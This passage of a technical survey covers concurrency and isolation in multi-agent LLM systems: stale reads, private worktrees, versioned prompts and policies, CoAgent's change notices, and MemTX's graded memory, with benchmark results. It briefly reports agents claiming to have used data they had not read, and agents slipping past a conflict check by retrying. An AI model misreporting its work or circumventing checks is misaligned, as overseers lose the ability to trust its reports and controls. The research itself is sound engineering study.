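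Such a check can easily miss an outdated read. One of Khan's own runtimes, the programs that carry out agents' reads and writes, checks an operation's reads at commit only if the operation writes to the shared memory. An agent that sorts support tickets can read an old version of a ticket, decide on a priority and pass the decision to the next agent in a message. Because the first agent wrote nothing to the shared memory, the runtime doesn't check its read, and the next agent acts on the outdated decision. Read-only operations in a database rarely cause this problem, but an agent's messages often matter as much as its writes.

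### What the proofs cover

Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to verify 274 statements. They show that the detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordering report every instance in a recorded history and nothing else. The detector for causal cascades works from logs that don't record which operations depended on which, so it flags any value that no logged operation produced, including harmless starting values.

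The proofs also show that each level excludes its anomalies, but the strength of the evidence differs between levels. Only L0 and L1 run in what Khan calls deployed code, which consists of three runtimes that Khan built and ran with live model agents. Two of these exclude stale generation unconditionally. The third, which skips read-only operations, excludes it only if every operation writes something. For L2, Khan verified an executable version and also ran it on sessions from three model families in which a supervisor could withdraw another agent's plan. Khan also verified executable code for L3 and L4, but has tested it only on artificial schedules. These results don't show that commercial agent frameworks offer any of these levels. Khan did reproduce a lost update already listed as an open issue in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, and showed that its fix amounts to a step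 from L0 to L1.

The proofs rest on assumptions that Verus did not check. The main one is that the ordinary lock in the Rust library works as described, because the proofs treat operations as happening one at a time and rely on the lock to ensure this.

Khan also assumes deterministic generation, which means that what an agent reads and the tools it can see fully determine what it writes. Real models usually sample their output at random, so the same input can lead to different results. The proofs don't depend on this assumption because they concern only recorded reads and writes. The assumption does affect whether we can infer that an outdated value changed the result from the fact that an agent read it. An editor that sees an old draft but doesn't use it to write a definition would have written much the same thing with the current draft. When Khan reran agents with the fresh value, their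 decisions changed anywhere from never to always, depending on the agent's role. The assumption fits systems that recover from crashes by replaying recorded model outputs. In other systems, a detected anomaly shows only that something may have gone wrong, and a run without anomalies doesn't guarantee that the next run will have none.

### A private copy for each agent

Git, the standard version control system, provides a convenient way to hide unfinished work. It can give each agent its own working copy of a repository, called a worktree. The agent edits its copy, commits its changes to a separate branch, and merges the branch into the main version. Yang and colleagues suggest one branch per subtask, with tests and automatic conflict checks before each merge.

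Geng and Neubig (2026) tested this arrangement in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*. A manager agent divides a job among engineer agents, each with its own worktree. The engineers run tests before submitting their work, and if a merge fails, the submitting engineer fetches the latest main version and resolves the conflict. For comparison, Geng and Neubig put all the engineers in one shared workspace, where the manager told them to stay out of each other's files.

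With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PaperBench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, separate worktrees scored 63.3 percent and the shared workspace 55.5. A single agent scored 57.2, so adding agents in a shared workspace lowered the score. On Commit0-Lite, where agents write Python libraries, the scores were 59.1 with worktrees, 56.1 in the shared workspace and 53.1 for a single agent. The gap between worktrees and the shared workspace is probably smaller there because the tasks come with a clear file structure, which makes it easier to keep agents apart. These results are good evidence for hiding unfinished edits, at least in programming, but the team with worktrees was slower than the single agent on both benchmarks and cost more.

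But a private copy also hides other agents' finished work, and merging doesn't catch every conflict that results. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. A textual conflict occurs when two branches change the same lines, and Git reports it. A build conflict appears only when someone compiles or checks the merged program. For example, if one agent renames a function and another adds a file that calls it by its old name, Git merges the files without reporting a conflict, but the program breaks. In a semantic conflict, the merged program runs but does the wrong thing. If one agent changes prices from euros to cents and another adds a delivery fee in euros, the totals will be wrong.

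Tests catch some of these conflicts, but Geng and Neubig's engineers run tests in their own copies, so a test can pass against code that another engineer has since changed. *Claim Plane* (2026) argues more generally that worktrees "isolate bytes" without showing that two changes are compatible. It has agents declare their intended changes before they write, so the system can refuse incompatible plans early. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that current tools synchronize files but not the assumptions behind them, and calls for conflict checks that also cover plans, tests and memory.

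Lyu and colleagues recorded a case that shows why merging falls short of serializability. On a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together to run many services, a faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of them, geo, using whatever version geo was running.

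Agent A listed the services and found three to repair. Agent B read geo's version, which was still the bad one, and built the trial copy from it. Agent A then repaired the three services. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy stayed on the bad version, ready to receive real traffic at the next release. This could not have happened if the agents had run one at a time, in either order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the trial copy and repaired it too.

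The two agents wrote to different objects, so a merge would have reported no conflict. Each agent read something before the other changed it, which in Adya's terms creates a cycle of two anti-dependencies, as in write skew. Lyu and colleagues therefore compare the use of private copies, which they call fork and merge, to the read committed isolation level. A worktree is arguably somewhat stronger, because the agent reads from one fixed version throughout, as under snapshot isolation. But snapshot isolation also permits write skew, so the trial copy would have ended up on the bad version under either level.

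Having another model review the merge doesn't solve the problem either. Lyu and colleagues point out that the reviewer would have to work out each agent's intentions from the merged code alone, and usually can't. Private copies also require state that is easy to copy, which rules out a running cluster or an airline's booking system.

### When prompts, policies and tools change

An agent also depends on things that other agents don't change. While it waits for approval, its operators can change its prompt, replace the model behind an unchanged name or publish a new policy. Mozafari treats each update as a write by a concurrent transaction and asks which updates a running workflow should see. Many frameworks save a paused workflow's progress, but that alone doesn't pin the versions of everything the workflow relies on. Mozafari defines four anomalies that can occur when those versions aren't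 pinned.

- Semantic read skew: one workflow uses two versions of the same resource. It judges some vendors under the old policy and others under the new one. Despite the name, this is closer to a non-repeatable read than to read skew in a database.
- Compatibility skew: a workflow combines resources that don't fit together. A search index stores documents as numbers computed by an embedding model, and a query must use the same model. With a different one, the search may run normally and return the wrong document.
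- Context escape: a workflow starts a helper agent, which should follow the policy its parent was using but picks up the new one instead.
- Merge skew: two branches of a workflow each use a consistent set of resources, but the sets conflict, and the workflow combines their results anyway.

Three guarantees prevent these problems. Stability means that a workflow keeps the first version of a resource it uses. Compatibility means that the system checks declared requirements, such as which embedding model an index needs. Inheritance means that resumed steps, helpers and branches keep the choices and requirements of the workflow they came from. Mozafari combines these guarantees into four levels.

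| Level | Stability | Compatibility | Inheritance | Anomalies still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Read Committed | No | No | No | All four |
| Repeatable Semantic Read | Yes | No | Yes | Compatibility skew, merge skew |
| Compatible Read | No | Yes | Yes | Semantic read skew, merge skew |
| Semantic Snapshot Isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Semantic Snapshot Isolation looks for a set of resource versions that work together, whatever their dates, whereas a database snapshot fixes everything at one moment in time. Dates don't determine compatibility, because an old index may still fit the embedding model that built it, while two resources published on the same day may be incompatible.

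A stable view can become outdated, as Mozafari acknowledges. If a stricter policy appears while a compliance agent waits for approval, Semantic Snapshot Isolation makes the agent finish under the old policy. Its report is consistent but may no longer be acceptable. When a value changes, Khan's L1 would instead reject the agent's result as stale. Both approaches avoid mixing old and new values, but neither is right in every case. A reworded prompt can probably wait until the next run, but a policy that bans a vendor probably needs to apply to the current one.

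Mozafari built a prototype called SemIso and tested it in LangGraph on small workflows designed to trigger each anomaly. LangGraph's default behaviour allowed all four anomalies, and SemIso at its strictest level prevented all of them. Fixing every version at the start also prevented them if all the workflow's resources were known by then, but it failed when the agent chose a tool only after seeing new evidence. SemIso still worked in that case. SemIso relies on people to declare which resources are compatible, so it can't catch conflicts they haven't described.

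To find out whether real software is at risk, Mozafari examined the 100 most-starred public repositories with working LangGraph code in Python. Fifty-four had workflows that could pause and resume. Mozafari counted a codebase as exposed if such a workflow used resources that could change and the code did not visibly pin their versions. Four of the 54 (7.4 percent) were exposed.

The audit establishes that the conditions for the four anomalies exist in real code, but it cannot show that any of them ever happened, because Mozafari read the code and did not observe the workflows running. It may overstate the risk, since a company can pin versions through settings that don't appear in its repository. Four cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, and popular public projects may differ from the private systems that companies run.

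Mozafari's levels cover workflows that only read shared resources. If a workflow also updates a shared memory or takes actions that others can see, it needs a guarantee closer to serializability, which Mozafari leaves to future work.

### Does hiding pending work prevent collaboration?

One objection is that people who work together show each other drafts. Two agents building halves of the same program may each need to know the other's plans long before either has finished. An agent that sees only committed state may duplicate work or build on a design that its partner has already abandoned.

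Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, respond with semantic isolation, which governs what agents working at the same time may share. Mozafari uses the same name for a different idea. Sun, Wang and Li aim to prevent interference that would make a result invalid while still allowing "safe information sharing". How much agents share depends on how their tasks are related. Agents with independent tasks get separate resources and run in parallel. Agents that build something together keep separate branches, periodically exchange structured intermediate results, and merge later. Agents that compete to solve the same problem work in sealed environments, and the system keeps the most promising attempt.

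This is a sensible compromise, but most of the difficulty is in deciding which intermediate results are reliable enough to be "safe" to share. Sun and colleagues suggest that a trained model could choose the policy for each task, but they haven't tested that. Their experiments also don't compare collaborating agents that exchange drafts with ones that don't.

They tested a data analysis agent that commits a step only after checking it for errors and for support in the evidence. When they let failed steps into the agent's workspace and memory, its score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 percent. The result comes from one subject area of one benchmark, where scores on individual tasks varied considerably between runs. It also concerns an agent's own failed attempts, so it is weak evidence on whether agents should see each other's drafts. It does support checking work before committing it, which isolation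 alone doesn't require. Khan's model, for example, treats a value that an agent made up like any other committed value.

A simpler reply is that agents can commit smaller pieces. Where a task needs it, Geng and Neubig's manager first commits placeholder versions of the functions, so that every engineer knows what the others will provide. An engineer can start on a unit only once the work it depends on is in the main version. This lets the engineers share a great deal without seeing each other's half-finished edits. As with sagas, the drawback is that if the job fails later, other agents may already have built on the parts committed early.

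## The case for showing pending state and letting the agent adjust

Even a small commit needs a place to hold work until it is ready, which many systems that agents work on lack. An agent repairing a live Kubernetes cluster has to apply its change and watch the effect before it can choose its next step. Lyu and colleagues therefore let agents work with pending state. Their program, CoAgent, sits between the agents and their tools and sends notices of changes.

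### Why locks and restarts suit agents badly

Agents read so widely that conflicts are common, which makes long lock waits and wasteful restarts matter more. They search entire repositories and list every object in a cluster, so almost any change by another agent touches something they have read. Most of these changes, such as a new line in a log file that an agent once scanned, don't matter, but a lock or a validation check treats them all as conflicts.

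Databases must also be able to hold a write back until commit or undo it after an abort, but a live cluster may allow neither. If CoAgent held a deployment in a buffer, the deployment wouldn't be running, so the agent couldn't test it. A process that has already run may have had irreversible effects.

Lyu and colleagues argue that databases block or abort transactions because an ordinary program can't judge whether a conflict matters or repair its own work. A language model can do both, at least sometimes.

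This contrast is overdrawn, because databases have repaired transactions before. *Transaction Repair* (Veldhuizen, 2014) describes a database that runs each transaction in its own branch and puts them all in a fixed order. It records which data could affect each transaction's result. If an earlier transaction changes some of that data, the database sends a correction to the later one and recomputes only the affected parts. This works because programmers write the transactions in a language that lets the database find every dependency. An agent's reasoning leaves no such record, and CoAgent relies on the model's judgment instead.

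### The trial copy again

In the cluster case from the previous section, agent A repaired three services while agent B built a trial copy, or canary, of the service geo. At 4.5 seconds into the recorded run, B read geo's version, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy. A did not repair geo until 8.2 seconds, so the copy kept the bad version. Each read returned the value that was correct at the time.

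Lyu and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that a stronger model would have done no better. Agent A listed the services again before finishing, saw the new copy, and decided it was not part of the incident. A more careful agent might have checked the copy's version.

When the two agents ran under CoAgent, A repaired geo at 15.7 seconds, which triggered a notice to B with the new version. B reread geo, worked out that only its trial copy's version was wrong, and fixed that with one command. The correction was complete 6.4 seconds after A's repair, and neither agent had to wait or restart.

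### Why notices need an order

Notifying every agent of every relevant change can keep agents busy forever. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to y/2 and another must set y to x/2. Both values start at 16, and the agents work at the same speed.

| Moment | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
| Both agents write | 8 | 8 |
| Both react to the other's change | 4 | 4 |
| Both react again | 2 | 2 |

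Each correction makes the other agent's result wrong, so the values keep halving and the run never ends. If the agents had run one at a time, they would have stopped at x = 8 and y = 4, or at x = 4 and y = 8, depending on which went first.

CoAgent avoids the loop by ranking the agents at launch and sending notices only from lower ranks to higher ones. Suppose the rank 1 agent sets x to 8. It never has to react to y. The rank 2 agent may first set y to 8, based on the old x, but after the notice it sets y to 4 and stops. The agents work at the same time and get the same result as if they had run in rank order.

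### The protocol step by step

Lyu and colleagues call the full protocol Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order, or MTPO. It works as follows.

1. CoAgent gives every agent a rank at launch. The finished run has to match the result of running the agents one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads an object, it gets the value produced by the writes so far of agents at or below its own rank. It can therefore see pending work by lower-ranked agents but not by higher-ranked ones.
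3. When an agent writes, the change takes effect on the live system at once.
4. If the write changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent sends that agent a notice with the new value. The agent receives it before its next stretch of inference and decides what to redo.
5. If a write arrives after a higher-ranked agent has already written to the same object, CoAgent puts the writes in rank order.

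The second step is the hardest to carry out on a live system, which may already contain changes that the reader shouldn't see. CoAgent keeps old versions of things that are easy to copy, such as files. For things it can't copy, such as a list of running containers, it saves the output of the listing command after each change. If neither method works, it temporarily undoes the higher-ranked writes.

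The fifth step depends on the kind of write. Suppose a service runs two copies, agent 2 sets the number to 5, and agent 1 then sets it to 3. In rank order, agent 1's write comes first and agent 2's replaces it, so CoAgent records the 3 and leaves the live system at 5. If agent 2 had instead doubled the number to 4, CoAgent would have to undo the doubling, apply agent 1's 3, and repeat the doubling to get 6.

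An agent cannot commit until it has dealt with all its notices, and a new notice can reopen work that seemed finished.

### What the guarantee assumes

A run under the protocol is serializable once every agent has finished writing and no notices are outstanding. It is then equivalent to a serial run in rank order, and every object has the value that the serial run would have left.

In their proof, Lyu and colleagues first construct an idealized run in which every write happens once, in rank order, and every read returns the right value for the reader's rank. All of Adya's dependency arrows in this run point from lower ranks to higher ones, so they can't form a cycle. The real run has the same outcome because CoAgent has reordered the writes and the agents have corrected whatever depended on outdated reads.

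The result rests on three assumptions about the agents.

- Each agent would complete its task if it ran alone from a suitable starting state.
- Agents act on shared state only through registered tools that declare what they read and write, and they deal with each notice before acting again.
- A notified agent repairs its work correctly. It recognizes whether the change affects its plan and redoes exactly the steps that depended on the old value.

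The third assumption is the most demanding, because MTPO's guarantee of serializability can fail whenever an agent misunderstands a notice. Two-phase locking guarantees serializability as long as the program respects the locks, even if the program's logic is faulty.

The first assumption excludes agents that give up, but the classic danger of a dirty read is that the writer aborts. If the trip agent abandons its trip, CoAgent could undo the reversible bookings and notify the meetings agent, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The result also doesn't cover the time before all the agents have finished, when customers using the live cluster may see a combination of changes that no serial run would have produced.

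### Saving work that has been paid for

Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* makes a related argument about Foundation, a memory system in which many agents maintain a shared wiki. Foundation is a product of Chroma, a company that sells data storage for AI applications. Foundation's designers wanted to keep as much of the agents' reasoning as possible because it costs money to produce.

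Foundation therefore never rolls back a finished edit. An agent locks each page when it first reads it, so no other agent can read or change that page while the first one works. If an older job needs the page, the younger job loses its locks and starts again, but the edits it has already made stay on the wiki for others to find. After one such restart, an agent found a section about a disk failure already on the wiki and recognized it as its own earlier work.

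An earlier version used Git to resolve conflicts and wasted more finished work than anything else Chroma tried. Escriva describes eight abandoned updates. Agents gave up on seven because of conflicts or outdated reads, and the eighth was unnecessary.

This is a vendor's account, and it gives no error rate for the resulting wiki, only the judgment that the anomalies "appear benign". Unfinished work also matters less in a wiki, because a correct paragraph remains useful even if the rest of the job never happens. When an agent books a trip, a flight without a hotel may be worse than no trip at all.

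Khan weighs the same drawbacks and recommends locking when wasted inference is worse than a missed chance to collaborate. In Khan's runtime, an agent takes the lock before it reads anything, so if the lock isn't free, the system drops the operation before the model does most of its work. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Khan's operations cover a single read, generation and write, while Lyu and colleagues treat an agent's entire task as one transaction. Holding a lock is often acceptable for one generation but rarely for a task that takes all afternoon.

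### Databases that read uncommitted data

Some databases also let transactions read pending data on purpose. In *High-Performance Concurrency Control Mechanisms for Main-Memory Databases*, Larson, Blanas and colleagues (2012) describe a "speculative read", in which one transaction reads what another has written while the writer is waiting only for final checks and for its log to reach permanent storage.

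The reader then has a commit dependency on the writer: it can commit only if the writer does, as in the recoverable executions described earlier. Each transaction keeps a count of its unresolved dependencies and waits until the count reaches zero. Transactions wait only for older ones, so they can't wait for each other in a circle.

Guo and colleagues went further in *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* (2021). Their protocol, Bamboo, makes an item readable as soon as a transaction has changed it for the last time, even if that transaction still has other work to do. In tests where many transactions needed the same item, Bamboo ran up to 19 times as fast as the standard methods. However, releasing items this early increases the risk of cascading aborts.

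These databases also keep speculative values away from users. According to Microsoft's *Transactions with memory-optimized tables*, a SQL Server transaction with an unresolved dependency on an earlier transaction can't return results to the calling program. If the earlier transaction fails, the dependent one fails with error 41301, and the program normally retries from the beginning.

An agent can't start over as cleanly, because the value is already in its context and may have influenced its plan. CoAgent's agents also take a bigger risk, because they may rely on another agent that has hours of work left and could still change its plan, while the reader in Larson and colleagues' database relies on a transaction that has finished its work. A more cautious agent system could follow the database rule and show an agent's work to other agents only once it is complete and awaiting approval.

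### When an agent misjudges a notice

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered in 5 of 100 trials. The tests used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, so stronger models may do better. But they paired only two agents at a time, and an agent in a busy system may receive many more notices. At the same error rate, an agent that received twenty notices per run would misjudge at least one in 64 percent of runs, assuming its errors were independent.

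The content of the notice makes a large difference. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, agents told only that a file had changed still gave many wrong answers. When the agents had to look at the exact change, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 36, 31 and 38 of the 40 questions correctly. All three got all 40 right with Concord, the researchers' own system, which either corrects the outdated text in the context or removes it and makes the agent read the file again.

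GLM 5.2's runs suggest why bare notices failed. The model was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after a notice, but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't. CoAgent includes the new value in its notices, which should help. But Concord repairs only what the agent has read, not the plans and summaries based on it, and CoAgent depends on the agent to repair those.

Plans can be hard to repair because a change may affect code that doesn't exist yet. In an example from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), one agent speeds up a shop's price lookups by keeping copies of the prices in memory, while another is adding a function that updates many prices in the database at once. To respond correctly to a notice of the first agent's change, the second agent has to realize that its new function must also clear the copies, or customers will see the old prices.

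They also tested whether a message could prevent such failures. GPT-5.5 wrote code that used functions from Django, a web framework, while a script changed how those functions worked. Without a message, 105 of 108 runs contained code that failed once the changes were combined. A message describing the change fixed 82 percent of runs. Each message was complete and accurate and described a finished change, so the result doesn't show how well agents handle messages about unfinished work.

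New information can also confuse a model if it arrives late. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted new information while models were reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the information arrived late, often because the models treated the update as possibly wrong or failed to use it. Most of the models were fairly small, and a short instruction about the update removed the problem on the easier mathematics tests. CoAgent probably avoids some of this problem by waiting until the current stretch of inference ends.

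Web agents have similar trouble with changes from users. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) added a missing requirement after an agent had completed about 60 percent of its original run. Claude Opus 4.5 then succeeded on 55 percent of the tasks, compared with 13 percent when it never received the requirement. The update clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were due to the late update and how many to the difficulty of the tasks.

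Mraz and colleagues suggest accepting an agent's repair only if the resulting state satisfies the application's own rules, so the system doesn't have to trust the agent's judgment completely. In the cluster case, the rule could be that a trial copy must run the same version as the live service. A program could check that without a model, but only if someone had thought to write the rule down.

### When a write has no inverse

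CoAgent can reorder writes only if it can undo them, so each tool that writes comes with a script that reverses its action. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, it saves the contents that the script would need to restore. CoAgent blocks actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every lower-ranked agent has committed. An agent that has to pay for something may wait a long time because it got a high rank at launch.

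Many actions fall between these cases. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes reversible actions, which have an exact inverse, from compensable ones, where a further action can reach an acceptable state but not restore the original one. If somebody registers "cancel the hotel" as the reverse of "book the hotel", CoAgent might cancel and rebook a room just to put two writes in order, and the traveller could pay a cancellation fee each time. The email rule would be safer here, but the person or model that builds the tool has to recognize that.

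Reversal can also fail. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents' ability to recover from failures at five points, including during compensation and after a change has taken effect but before the confirmation arrives. In the second case, the agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. Even a successful reversal may not be enough if someone saw the earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a local file doesn't prove that a disclosure has been undone.

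### When reads bypass the declared tools

CoAgent can notify an agent only about items it has detected the agent reading. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) measured how often a shared store misses these reads when it tracks them through the requests it receives. On the main workload, 73.9 percent of the items that agents used in a step didn't appear among their requests during that step, compared with 7.4 percent on another workload.

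Many of the missing items were probably already in the agents' contexts from earlier steps. When Khan counted everything an agent had requested since the session began, the log covered 99.8 percent of the items agents reported using. But agents often claimed to have used items they hadn't. After correcting for this, Khan puts the real coverage below 70 percent.

CoAgent deals with part of this problem by keeping a record of what an agent reads throughout its task. It also doesn't let working agents run arbitrary commands. If an agent needs a new tool, it asks a separate agent called the ToolSmith, which can inspect the system but not change it. The ToolSmith builds the tool, declares what the tool reads and writes, and adds a reversal script when possible. Over 71 cluster tasks, the ToolSmith built 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes had a working reversal.

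These declarations can still be wrong because the ToolSmith is a language model, and a single command to a cluster can trigger changes to objects not named in it. CoAgent also can't detect changes that people make outside it. If an engineer repairs geo by hand, agent B isn't notified, and its trial copy stays on the bad version.

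## The case for grading visibility by what the reader will do

Even CoAgent, which lets agents work with pending state, holds back emails and payments until every lower-ranked agent has committed. A third view makes this precaution the main rule, so an agent may read tentative information for low-stakes work but must not rely on it for actions that can't be undone.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago and that nothing has contradicted since. If an agent is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than the occasional mistake. Before sending something valuable, the agent should confirm the address, and decline if it can't. The memory is identical in both cases, so no score based on the memory alone can give the right answer in both.

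Their model compares the cost of a mistake with the costs of checking and declining. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the address is wrong, declining costs 10, and a check costs 1 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. The agent should go ahead if a mistake would cost less than about 31, check first if it would cost between 31 and 720, and decline without checking if it would cost more. Even after the check confirms the address, there is still a 1.2 percent chance that it is wrong, and above 720 that risk is too large to justify the check.

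Wang and colleagues also built a system that applies this reasoning. When they kept the memory and the action the same and changed only how serious a mistake would be, the system checked none of the low-stakes cases, 15.8 percent of the medium-stakes ones and 62.8 percent of the high-stakes ones. Its rate of harmful actions in the high-stakes cases was zero, compared with 64.2 percent when it ignored the stakes.

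### How MemTX grades memory

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a memory that several agents share. It treats saving an observation and accepting it as a basis for action as separate steps. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) describes a simpler design of this kind, which separately stores confirmed facts, claims awaiting verification, and superseded or rejected records. MemTX has more grades and uses them to control what agents can read and do.

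Each MemTX record states a value for some attribute of some entity, for example that order 841 is eligible for a refund. It also contains:

- its source, with a weight for the source's authority;
- its permissions, which name an owner, the roles that may read or write it, and whether it is private, shared or public;
- links to the records it was derived from;
- its type, such as a belief, a summary, a profile or a tool action;
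- the period for which it is valid;
- the writer's confidence in it.

A record can be in one of eight states.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Raw | An observation that no transaction has staged yet |
| Tentative | A draft in an open transaction |
| Validated | A draft that has passed validation but is not yet committed |
| Committed | An accepted belief |
| Action-safe | A belief accepted under the strictest risk tier |
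| Quarantined | A record that failed a check or needs rebuilding |
| Superseded | A belief that a newer value has replaced |
| Revoked | A belief that has been permanently withdrawn |

Agents read at one of five levels. Raw read shows everything, including drafts. Committed read and the three stricter levels hide other agents' drafts. The stricter levels are verified read; causally stable read, which also hides records that depend on something awaiting withdrawal; and action-safe read, which shows only action-safe records.

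The harness assigns each transaction one of four risk tiers: low, medium, high or external-action. The external-action tier is for tasks meant to change something outside the system. The tier determines the read level. Agents can't choose their own tier, so a compromised agent can't give itself a more lenient tier.

When a transaction tries to commit, MemTX checks each draft in four steps.

1. Evidence: the writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9.
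2. Validity: the record must be valid at the current time.
3. Conflict: if another value for the same attribute was committed after the transaction began, MemTX rejects the draft as out of date, however authoritative its source. Otherwise the more authoritative source wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This step also rejects drafts that are derived from revoked records or that copy private information into a more public record.
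4. Dependencies: nothing the draft was derived from, directly or indirectly, may be awaiting withdrawal.

Drafts that pass become committed, or action-safe if the transaction is in the external-action tier. Drafts that fail go into quarantine with a stated reason.

### A refund from lookup to revocation

In the running example, a support agent looks up order 841, and the tool reports that the order is eligible for a refund. The agent stages this result as a tentative record, which other agents can't see unless they use raw read. If the support agent tries to issue the refund while the record is still tentative, MemTX blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent can then commit or abort the record and try again.

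At every tier, MemTX blocks an irreversible call while any draft outside the transaction's snapshot is still open, including the agent's own drafts. This condition alone is the weak gate. The strong gate, which applies only in the external-action tier, also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe record. The first condition covers all open drafts, even unrelated ones, so in a busy memory one agent's unfinished note about another customer could delay the refund. The tests described below involve at most three agents per case, so they probably reveal little about such delays.

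Suppose the agent commits the record and issues the refund, and the lookup later proves wrong. When someone revokes the record, MemTX follows its links to everything derived from it. It revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries and profiles so that agents can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It logs that reversible tool actions are due for compensation, but doesn't carry it out, and logs irreversible actions as leaked effects. The refund is irreversible, but the log links it to the false record behind it.

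### The tests and their results

No existing benchmark combined concurrent writers with retractions, so Li, Wang and colleagues wrote 90 cases. Sixty are traps, which cover corrupted tool results, late writes based on old information, reads of drafts, contradictory facts, leaks of private information, and incomplete repair after a retraction. The other 30 are legitimate tasks that a system should not block. A harder set of 56 cases has 16 legitimate tasks and 40 traps that combine several of these problems.

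The paper compares MemTX with eight baselines. Five were reimplementations of published systems, including Khan's, and three were copies of those systems with one MemTX feature added. All nine used the same prompts and tools, and a program graded the results by fixed rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks that MemTX and the best baseline completed correctly for each model and test set.

| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best baseline, 90 cases | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best baseline, 56 harder cases |
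|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

With GPT-5.5, the difference on the 90 cases was not statistically significant. In a separate test of 24 refund episodes, MemTX led to no harmful refunds with any model, while the best baseline had a harm rate of 12.5 or 25 percent, depending on the model. MemTX still allowed at least 93 percent of legitimate actions with every model, about as many as the baselines did.

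The evidence for five separate read levels is much weaker. In a scripted version of the 90 cases, with no model involved, raw read scored 68.9 percent, while committed read and the three stricter levels each scored 80.0 percent. This supports hiding drafts, as the committed-only view recommends, but it doesn't show that finer grades add anything.

A test of the risk tiers provides better evidence for grading. Li, Wang and colleagues used a memory whose records had not yet become action-safe, and first put every transaction in the external-action tier. GPT-5.5's score on the harder cases fell from 92.9 to 62.5 percent because the agents could no longer see ordinary committed records. When they used that tier only for tasks whose instructions named an irreversible tool, the score stayed at 92.9 percent. Qwen2.5-14B, the weakest model on these cases, scored lower under both rules, but its score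 fell less under the selective one. Once the records had become action-safe, putting every transaction in the external-action tier changed the other four models' results by at most one case. Grading by task therefore seems most useful while a memory is new.

The MemTX paper also checks the system's code for two properties: that the gate enforces its conditions, and that repair reaches every recorded descendant of a retracted record. A program examined all 5,530,160 states that a simplified version could reach in ten steps with four records and three concurrent transactions, and found no violations. Another 10,000 random runs found none either. This work revealed that aborting a transaction could leave some derived records unrepaired, and that case was kept as a test. The exhaustive check is strong evidence for small configurations but can't rule out errors in larger ones.

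### What MemTX can miss

The strong gate requires at least one action-safe record in the snapshot, but that record can be unrelated to the action. For example, a confirmed delivery address could satisfy the gate for a refund based on a false eligibility claim. Li, Wang and colleagues confirmed in a scripted test that an unrelated record is enough. Their main results come only from low- and medium-risk transactions, so they test the weak gate. Models faced the strong gate only in the separate test of the tiers.

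Repair depends on recorded links, so MemTX never repairs a record whose origin an agent failed to declare. In one group of harder cases, an agent copies private information into a shared summary and then acts on it. All five models failed every one of these cases under all nine systems. GPT-5.5, for example, copied the information without naming its source, so MemTX had nothing to check.

Agents can also get around the conflict check by retrying. MemTX rejects a late write that would overwrite a newer correction. If the agent retries in a new transaction, the snapshot already includes the correction, so the write no longer counts as late. A more authoritative source can then replace the correct value with the old one.

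The test cases somewhat favour MemTX, because in each group of harder traps a system without a particular MemTX component is almost bound to fail. This is a reasonable way to test whether the components work, but it doesn't show how often agents would meet such problems in ordinary use.

The copying failure also suggests a broader objection to grading reads. MemTX can give the agent a stricter view of memory for a payment, but tentative facts it read earlier for low-stakes work are still in its context. So the system also needs to check the facts behind an action when the agent acts.

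### Blocking only the changes that matter

A check of this kind, called a commit guard, can easily be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to promote a data snapshot that it has read is validated. The snapshot's version number changes if someone updates an audit field before the agent acts, and also if the snapshot fails a new validation, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

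The experiment used matching harmful and harmless changes for 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. It compared three guards by running the operations on a PostgreSQL database, with a change arriving just before each write.

| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions safely completed, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global epoch | Anything in the tracked state has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
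| Version | The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe write under the conditions they were built for. Without a guard, 45.5 percent of writes were unsafe. Checking the state first and writing in a separate step was just as unsafe, because the change arrived between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, this method was unsafe in at most 0.2 percent of attempts, so an ordinary test could easily miss the flaw.

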